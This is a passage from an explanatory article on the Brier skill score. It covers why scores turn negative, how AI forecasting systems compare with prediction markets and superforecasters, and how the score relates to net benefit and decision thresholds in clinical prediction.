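A calibrated agent has an expected score of q², which is never negative. The expected score falls below zero only when the agent's confidence p is more than twice its accuracy q. For example, if 25% of answers are right, a confidence of 25% gives an expected score of 0.06, a confidence of 50% gives 0, and a confidence of 75% gives −0.19. In the long run, a negative score on this test therefore always indicates overconfidence, and the agent would have scored higher with lower probabilities.

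A positive score is also easier to get with this formula than with one that measures against the event rate. On a yes/no question, a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can score 0.5 by giving each answer 50%. Goel and colleagues could hardly have used an event rate, because someone who knows nothing about an open-ended question can't list the possible answers.

GPT-5.5 did best, with a clearly positive score, and ranked the right answer first on 25% of the questions. Three models with public weights, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus, had negative scores in their recommended software. Goel and colleagues then gave the agents forecasting guidelines and better note-keeping tools, and all three scores rose above zero. The sign of the score depended on the surrounding software as well as the model.

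In another experiment, every agent began with the initial forecasts of Qwen3.6 Plus, the weakest of the five agents. All of them improved over the three months, though Qwen barely did. None reached zero, not even the agents that scored above zero when they started from their own forecasts, although the simulation showed the agents their negative scores. Even GPT-5.5 was often too confident. In 27% of the cases where its final top answer was wrong, it had given that answer a probability of at least 50%.

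### Worse than the market, but still useful

A language model can also score below zero because the reference forecast is very good. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, collected 4,974 yes/no questions that already had another forecast. Most of these forecasts came from prediction markets or groups of human forecasters, and the rest from statistical models of economic and other data. Tiwari and colleagues recalibrated these forecasts with earlier outcomes and used the results as the reference.

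The four models tested were freely available, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two from Meta's Llama family. The models could not search for news and did not see the existing forecast.

| Forecast | BS | BSS |
|---|---|---|
| Existing forecast, recalibrated | 0.0757 | 0 |
| Best language model alone | 0.0946 | −0.249 |
| Combination of the existing forecast and all four models | 0.0732 | 0.034 |

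The best model's squared error was 25% higher than the reference's, so replacing the existing forecasts with the model's would have been a mistake. But combining the existing forecasts with those of all four models gave a 3.4% improvement (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%).

The algebra shows how this can happen. Let g be the existing forecast and p the model's, and move g part of the way towards p, to g + λ(p − g). The Brier score changes by

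2λM + λ²A

where A is the average of (p − g)² and M is the average of (p − g)(g − y). M is negative if the model tends to disagree with the existing forecast in the right direction, for example by giving a lower probability when the existing forecast is too high. Replacing the forecast means setting λ to 1, which changes the score by 2M + A. That makes it worse if the model overshoots a lot, but a small enough step in the right direction always helps. The best λ is −M/A, and it lowers the Brier score by M²/A.

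If A is 0.04 and M is −0.01, replacing the existing forecast raises the Brier score by 0.02, while moving a quarter of the way lowers it by 0.0025. These invented values give almost the same result as the study, where the best model alone was 0.019 worse and the combination 0.0025 better. (The real combination used different weights for different sources and recalibrated the result.)

Tiwari and colleagues do not publish the event rate, so nobody can calculate the exact BSS against it from their figures. But the model's Brier score of 0.0946 is better than the constant forecast's for any event rate between 10.6% and 89.4%. Its BSS would be 0.41 at an event rate of 20% and 0.61 at 40%. The predictions that score −0.25 against the existing forecasts would therefore almost certainly have a high positive score against the event rate.

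The models helped most where few people had made forecasts. In the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation, the combined forecast moved on average 20% of the way towards the models' forecasts, compared with 3% in the quarter with the most. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

Tiwari and colleagues also tried giving the models the existing forecast. The models' own Brier score improved from 0.102 to 0.098, but the largest gain from combining the two forecasts fell by half, probably because the models partly copied the existing one. This made the models less useful to anyone who already had that forecast.

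A later test on 1,173 new questions found a similar gain of 0.0023, but its 95% interval includes zero (−0.0004 to 0.0049), so it does not confirm the result. Tiwari and colleagues also warn that they made the models' forecasts after the events, using models whose training data officially ended before the forecast dates. If some outcomes were in the training data anyway, the models would look better than they are.

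### Current models and the event rate

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems do far better than always forecasting the event rate. The clearest evidence is from ForecastBench, an ongoing benchmark on which AI systems and people forecast the same kinds of questions. Half of the questions in each round come from prediction markets and similar sites. In *The Copier Line*, a reanalysis of the public data up to August, Dominus (2026) calculates that market prices have a Brier score of 0.077 on these questions. A constant forecast could match that only if fewer than about 8% or more than about 92% of the questions resolved "yes". The top system, from Cassi AI, did at least as well as the market prices.

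Simpler setups do much worse. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models with and without the market price in the prompt. Without the price, they score 51.5 on the Brier Index for market questions, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.235. Always predicting 50% would give an index of 50, so these models may have little or no skill against the event rate.

That result is hard to reconcile with the 0.0946 that Tiwari and colleagues report for a model given neither market prices nor news. More than half of that model's questions came from prediction markets. The two results come from different questions and models, and ForecastBench adjusts its scores for difficulty, but the gap is large enough to take the warning about training data seriously.

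### Markets are harder to beat

Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price and found that 442 were significantly worse. None was reliably better after a correction for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the median forecast of a group of "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, came closest, since each was reliably better than the price when tested alone. On the 57 resolved market questions that the superforecasters answered, their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, which gives them a BSS of 0.17 relative to the market.

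This comparison uses the price from the day the forecasts were due, but the price in the forecasters' prompt was ten days older. On questions where both prices are known, the older one has a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767, so copying the older price would give a BSS of about −0.10. Some of the negative scores may therefore reflect only old information. But even when ForecastBench's own baseline models had the price, their Brier Index was 68.1, worse than the 70.9 for submitting that price unchanged.

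*FORECAST-DOJO* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 230 Polymarket events from March to May 2026, most with more than two possible outcomes. The models could search dated news but did not see the market prices. All 12 scored worse than the market. With squared errors summed over all outcomes, the best model had a Brier score of 0.546 and the market had 0.498, so the model's BSS against the market was about −0.10. Goel and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 was sometimes ahead of Polymarket, for instance on the Super Bowl winner, but did much worse on a British by-election and the Grammy awards.

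### Expert forecasters

AI systems have nearly caught up with human experts within about a year. In October 2025, the best model in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had a Brier score of 0.101 on ForecastBench, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. The model's BSS was therefore −0.25 with superforecasters as the reference. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

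The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so comparing them with newer AI forecasts requires a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human score comes from a single round. Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

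Live contests avoid that problem, and they also show AI and human forecasters performing at similar levels. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a summer tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

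*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026), the most recent comparison, matched a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus against a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's own scale, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system individually. A team of all 274 AI systems lost to the professionals by 12 points.

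## Does a better score mean better decisions?

People usually want a forecast to help them make a decision, such as whether to treat a patient or keep astronauts inside. The BSS measures the quality of the probabilities, not of the decisions based on them. A model can lead to better decisions than treating everyone or no one even when its BSS is −1, and to worse decisions even when its BSS is positive.

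### Thresholds and net benefit

Suppose a drug prevents relapses but has side effects. Let G be the gain from treating a patient who would otherwise relapse, and H the harm of treating one who would have stayed well. For a patient with risk q, treatment is worthwhile on average if qG is larger than (1 − q)H. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, derive the risk above which this holds:

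t = H/(G + H)

The decision threshold, t, is the risk of relapse above which treatment is expected to do more good than harm. If treating a patient who would otherwise relapse does nine times as much good as a needless treatment does harm, t is 10%. The threshold depends on the drug and on what patients care about, not on the model.

Net benefit (NB) grades decisions with the same weights. Suppose doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is at least t. Let TP be the number of treated patients who have the event (true positives) and FP the number who do not (false positives). Then

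NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

The factor t/(1 − t) equals H/G. A net benefit of 0.04 is therefore equivalent to correctly treating 4 of every 100 patients and treating no one needlessly. Treating no one has a net benefit of 0, and treating everyone has a net benefit of b − (1 − b)t/(1 − t). A model improves decisions at threshold t only if its net benefit is higher than both of these.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, rewrites the formula in terms of the share of patients treated, s, and the event rate among them, f:

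NB = s(f − t)/(1 − t)

The model beats treating no one if and only if the event rate among treated patients is above t, and it beats treating everyone if and only if the event rate among untreated patients is below t.

These conditions also apply to the flare warnings for astronauts. An X-class flare followed 4.3% of the warnings and 0.17% of the days without a warning, so following the warnings is better than always sheltering or never sheltering if the threshold lies between those two figures. That is the case if sheltering from one real flare is worth between about 22 and 570 needless days inside.

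### Three models for the same patients

The table again uses the 1,000 relapse patients, 200 with a 30% risk and 800 with a 5% risk. It compares three models: the calibrated model, a model that predicts 100% for the high-risk group and 0% for the rest, and the model trained on rebalanced data.

| Prediction for high-risk / low-risk patients | BSS | Treated at t = 10% | NB at 10% | NB at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
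| 30% / 5% | 0.11 | High-risk group | 0.044 | 0 |
| 100% / 0% | −1.00 | High-risk group | 0.044 | −0.08 |
| 79% / 32% | −1.09 | Everyone | 0 | −0.08 |

The second model is completely wrong about 180 patients: the 140 high-risk patients who stay well and the 40 low-risk patients who relapse. Its Brier score is therefore 0.18, twice the constant's 0.09. But a doctor with a treatment threshold of 10% would treat the same 200 people as with the calibrated model. Of these, 60 would have relapsed and 140 would not, so the net benefit is 0.06 − 0.14/9, or 0.044. Treating everyone and treating no one both have a net benefit of 0 at this threshold. Kattan and Gerds would call the model harmful, but at this threshold it leads to the best possible decisions based on the two risks.

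At a threshold of 50%, using the model is worse than treating no one. It still selects the whole high-risk group for treatment, although only 30% of them would relapse, so its net benefit is 0.06 − 0.14, or −0.08. The calibrated model selects no one for treatment at that threshold, so its net benefit is 0.

The rebalanced model has almost the same BSS as the second model but is much less useful. At a 10% threshold, using it means treating everyone, and it doesn't beat the better of the two simple policies at any threshold. Rebalancing multiplied the odds by nine, so a true risk of 10% appears as 50%. A doctor who knew this could still use the model by treating only patients with a predicted risk above 50%, which would restore the net benefit of 0.044.

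### What the Brier score averages

The Brier score does measure decisions, but for every possible threshold at once. Let FN be the number of untreated patients who have the event (false negatives), and define the loss at threshold t as

L(t) = t × FP/n + (1 − t) × FN/n

This equals (1 − t)(b − NB), so at any given threshold the model with the lower loss has the higher net benefit.

Now add up the loss for one patient over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A patient who has the event and a prediction of p goes untreated at every threshold above p, which costs 1 − t each time. The total is (1 − p)²/2. A patient without the event receives needless treatment at every threshold up to p, which costs t each time, and the total is p²/2. Both are half the patient's squared error. Averaged over the patients, this gives

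BS = 2 × the average of L(t) over all thresholds from 0 to 1

Papers scale the loss differently. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) gives the result without the factor of 2, while Zhu and colleagues include it. The factor does not affect rankings, and it cancels in the BSS.

The reference forecast also corresponds to a policy of treating everyone when the threshold t is below the event rate b and no one when t is above it. At every threshold, this is the better choice between treating everyone and treating no one. The BSS is therefore the share of this policy's total loss, over all thresholds, that the model removes. A model with a positive BSS improves decisions for at least some thresholds, and one with a negative BSS worsens them for at least some, but the sign does not show which thresholds these are.

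For the calibrated relapse model, all the improvement comes from thresholds between 5% and 30%. Clinicians using the model would treat everyone at thresholds below 5% and no one at thresholds above 30%, just as they would using the event rate alone. At a threshold of 10%, the model removes 44% of the loss, although its Brier skill score is only 0.11.

Meteorologists have known this result since 1966, when Murphy published it. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain it with a user who can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L. Such a user should act when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L, the user's threshold. They describe the BSS as the value of the forecasts averaged over all values of C/L, where perfect forecasts have a value of 1. This is slightly loose, because the BSS is the total saving divided by the total saving from perfect forecasts. For the relapse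 model, that gives 0.11, while averaging the separate percentages for each C/L would give 0.06.

### Why low thresholds matter

Few real decisions have thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the event is a rare harm and prevention is cheap, people act on small probabilities. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, collects estimates of C/L from earlier studies:

| Decision | C/L |
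|---|---|
| Loading extra fuel on aircraft | 0.01–0.12 |
| Protecting orchards | 0.02–0.05 |
| Drying raisins | 0.03 |
| Gritting roads in winter | 0.125 |

The Brier score gives thresholds above 12.5% seven times as much weight as those below. Richardson's example is a five-day forecast of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, which happens about 2% of the time. The Brier skill score (BSS) was 0.06, but the users who benefited most, those with a low cost-loss ratio (C/L), got about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts.

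The weighting can also affect how people build forecasts. Running a weather model more than 30 to 50 times per forecast improves the BSS only slightly. But when Richardson gave more weight to low thresholds and considered an event with a 1% rate, increasing the number of runs to several hundred could still help.

Other scores weight the thresholds differently. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) credits Schervish with proving that every proper score is a weighted mixture of losses like L(t). The logarithmic score uses the weight 1/[t(1 − t)], which is about 25 times as large at a threshold of 1% as at 50%, so it penalizes understating a small risk much more heavily than the Brier score does.

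### The case against the Brier score in medicine

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, tested the score on four comparisons that doctors might face. In their main example, a cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes is a fairly minor procedure, but leaving affected nodes in place leads to a recurrence, so low risk thresholds for surgery are appropriate.

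The choices include two tests. One detects 50% of affected patients (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of unaffected patients (its specificity), and the other has these figures reversed. The choices also include a calibrated model with an AUC of 0.75, and versions of it that multiply or divide every patient's odds by about 2.7. The BSS column is calculated from the published Brier scores.

| Policy, test or model | BS | BSS | NB at 5% | NB at 10% | NB at 20% |
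|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0.200 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 0.800 | −4.00 | 0.1579 | 0.1111 | 0 |
| Specific test | 0.117 | 0.27 | 0.0979 | 0.0956 | 0.0900 |
| Sensitive test | 0.139 | 0.13 | 0.1689 | 0.1456 | 0.0900 |
| Calibrated model | 0.139 | 0.13 | 0.1595 | 0.1236 | 0.0716 |
| Model that overestimates risk | 0.171 | −0.07 | 0.1583 | 0.1160 | 0.0423 |
| Model that underestimates risk | 0.154 | 0.04 | 0.1483 | 0.0986 | 0.0413 |

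The Brier scores for the tests use the disease frequency among patients with each result as the predicted probability. If a positive result counts as a probability of 1 and a negative result as 0 instead, the scores are 0.14 for the specific test and 0.41 for the sensitive one.

Of the two tests, the more specific one has the better Brier score, but the more sensitive one has the higher net benefit at a 5% threshold. The reverse can also happen. When the event rate is 70% and the threshold is 80%, the more sensitive of two tests has the better Brier score, even though the more specific one has the higher net benefit.

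At an event rate of 20%, treating no one gets a much better Brier score than treating everyone. But treating everyone has the higher net benefit at treatment thresholds of 5% and 10%.

With the same event rate and the tests scored as 1 and 0, the Brier score ranks the specific test first, the overestimating model second and the sensitive test last. Net benefit at 5% ranks them in the opposite order.

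Again at 20%, the model that underestimates risk has a better Brier score than the one that overestimates it, but the overestimating model has a higher net benefit at all three thresholds.

Assel and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the Brier score to decide whether to adopt a model or test in the clinic, or which of two is preferable. They say they still use it themselves in the early stages of building a model.

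The comparison of treating everyone with treating no one is the weakest of the four. It scores "treat everyone" as a prediction that every patient has the disease, but a doctor can treat everyone because a 20% risk is above a 5% threshold. Predicting 20% for every patient leads to the same decisions and has a BSS of 0.

The comparison of the two tests is fairer, and its result comes from averaging over thresholds. The sensitive test is better at thresholds below 20% and the specific test is better above 20%, so weighting all thresholds equally gives four fifths of the weight to the range where the specific test is better.

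The two models with opposite errors are the strongest evidence, because the sign of the BSS is misleading for both. The underestimating model has a positive score but does worse than treating everyone at thresholds of 5% and 10%. The overestimating model has a negative score but beats both simple policies at all three thresholds, though only barely at 5%. Hoessly's conditions explain the difference. Underestimation leaves some patients with risk above the threshold untreated, which does the most damage when the threshold is below the event rate, while overestimation does the most damage when the threshold is above it.

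Calibration protects against both errors. Hoessly cites a proof that using a model whose predictions match the observed frequencies is never worse, on average, than treating everyone or no one. So a calibrated model with a BSS of 0.01 may be of little use, but acting on it should do no harm on average. Calibration isn't necessary for good decisions at a particular threshold, however, as the relapse model that predicts 100% and 0% shows.

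### Replies and repairs

One reply is that the Brier score is useful when the decision threshold is uncertain. For independent decisions, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, recommend it in that case and net benefit when the threshold is known. Thresholds are often uncertain because patients differ. Zhu and colleagues give the example of cancer surgery, which might make sense at a 10% risk of progression for a younger patient but only at 20% for an older one.

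Net benefit at a single threshold also doesn't reflect errors elsewhere in the range of predicted risks. In one of Zhu and colleagues' simulations, a calibrated model and an overconfident copy of it both had a net benefit of 0.384 at a 30% threshold, because every prediction stayed on the same side of the threshold. The calibrated model had a BSS of 0.37, compared with 0.29 for the copy. A doctor with a different threshold, or a patient who wants to know the risk, would be better off with the calibrated model.

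But uncertainty about the threshold rarely extends from 0 to 1. Flores and colleagues therefore limit the average to a plausible range. Predictions below the range count as its lower end and predictions above it as its upper end. The calculation then takes the Brier score of these clipped predictions and subtracts the score that perfect predictions would get after the same clipping. For the relapse patients and a range of 5% to 20%, dividing by the result for a constant 10% gives these skill scores:

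| Prediction for high-risk / low-risk patients | Ordinary BSS | Skill for thresholds of 5–20% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% / 5% | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 100% / 0% | −1.00 | 0.34 |
| 79% / 32% | −1.09 | −0.42 |

Clipping makes the first two models identical, as it should, because they lead to the same decisions throughout the range. The limited score is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

When Flores and colleagues repeated Assel and colleagues' comparisons using the limited score, its rankings closely followed those of net benefit at a 5% threshold. They also tested the score on real breast cancer data, where doctors disagree on whether to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. They adjusted one model during training to suit a 2% threshold. Its Brier score was 0.0415, much worse than the 0.0263 of three other models, but its loss for thresholds from 1.66% to 3% was 18%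 lower than theirs. Its BSS was probably about −0.6, because the other three models had AUCs near 0.6 and so can hardly have done much better than the event rate.

Zhu and colleagues keep all the thresholds but weight them unequally, for instance with a curve that peaks at 12.5%, where missing a case is seven times as bad as a needless treatment. Their score stays strictly proper as long as every threshold has some weight. In the simulation with the overconfident copy, the original model and a second calibrated model had the same AUC (0.83) and BSS (0.37), but the original, which made better decisions at low thresholds, had a better weighted score. They suggest choosing the weights by showing doctors a set of patients with stated risks and recording which ones they would treat. Flores and colleagues object that doctors cannot easily specify how spread out such a curve should be, and consider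 a simple range easier to justify.

Both repairs work only if someone can say which thresholds are plausible. Net benefit needs the same information, and the plain BSS is popular partly because it doesn't require it. For a study of one well-defined treatment, a decision curve, which plots net benefit over the plausible range, shows more than either summary. The adjusted scores are more useful for choosing among many models, when someone has to reduce each one to a single number.

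### What current guidance recommends

In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), Van Calster and colleagues review 32 measures for medical prediction models. They consider it essential to report the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the event.

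According to the preprint, the BSS is acceptable but not essential, because reporting ranking and calibration separately is more informative. The preprint describes overall measures such as the BSS as more useful for comparing models on the same data.

The ovarian tumour model ADNEX shows why the guidance calls for a separate assessment of utility. In the test on 894 women, its BSS was 0.47, and recalibration raised it to 0.53. At the recommended threshold of 10% for more extensive surgery, however, net benefit rose only from 0.443 to 0.444. Extensive surgery for everyone would have had a net benefit of 0.428, so the original model's advantage was about 0.014. Almost half of the women had a malignant tumour, so extensive surgery for everyone was already a fairly good policy at that threshold. Still, ADNEX's advantage is equivalent to sparing 13 women in every 100 needless extensive surgery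 without missing any more cancers. The relapse model has a lower BSS, 0.11, but a larger advantage at the same threshold, 0.044.

### What to publish beside the BSS

A study that reports a BSS should give readers enough to interpret both its sign and its size. For the calibrated relapse model, tested on the 1,000 patients, the report might contain:

| Item | Relapse model | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
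| Cases and events | 1,000 patients, 100 relapses | How much evidence there is |
| Reference rate and its source | 10%, from the test patients | What a score of 0 means |
| BSS with 95% interval | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | Whether the sign could be due to chance |
| Calibration plot | Both groups on the diagonal | Whether recalibration could help |
| AUC | 0.72 | How well the model ranks patients |
| Net benefit at t = 10% | 0.044, against 0 for treating everyone or no one | Whether the model improves the decision |

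Van Calster and colleagues cite early advice to have at least 100 to 200 events, and note that more specific sample-size calculations now exist. They recommend intervals for most measures but not for net benefit, arguing that decision theory favours the option with the best expected result, however uncertain it is. Hoessly advises showing the uncertainty anyway, because net benefit varies from sample to sample like any other estimate. For the relapse model, the 95% interval would run from about 0.03 to 0.06. Readers who see the interval can still choose the option with the higher estimate, and it helps them judge whether to collect more data first.

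Researchers should also agree on the range of thresholds with doctors and patients before seeing the results. The model that predicts 100% and 0% looks excellent on a decision curve drawn from 5% to 30%, but does harm at every threshold outside that range.
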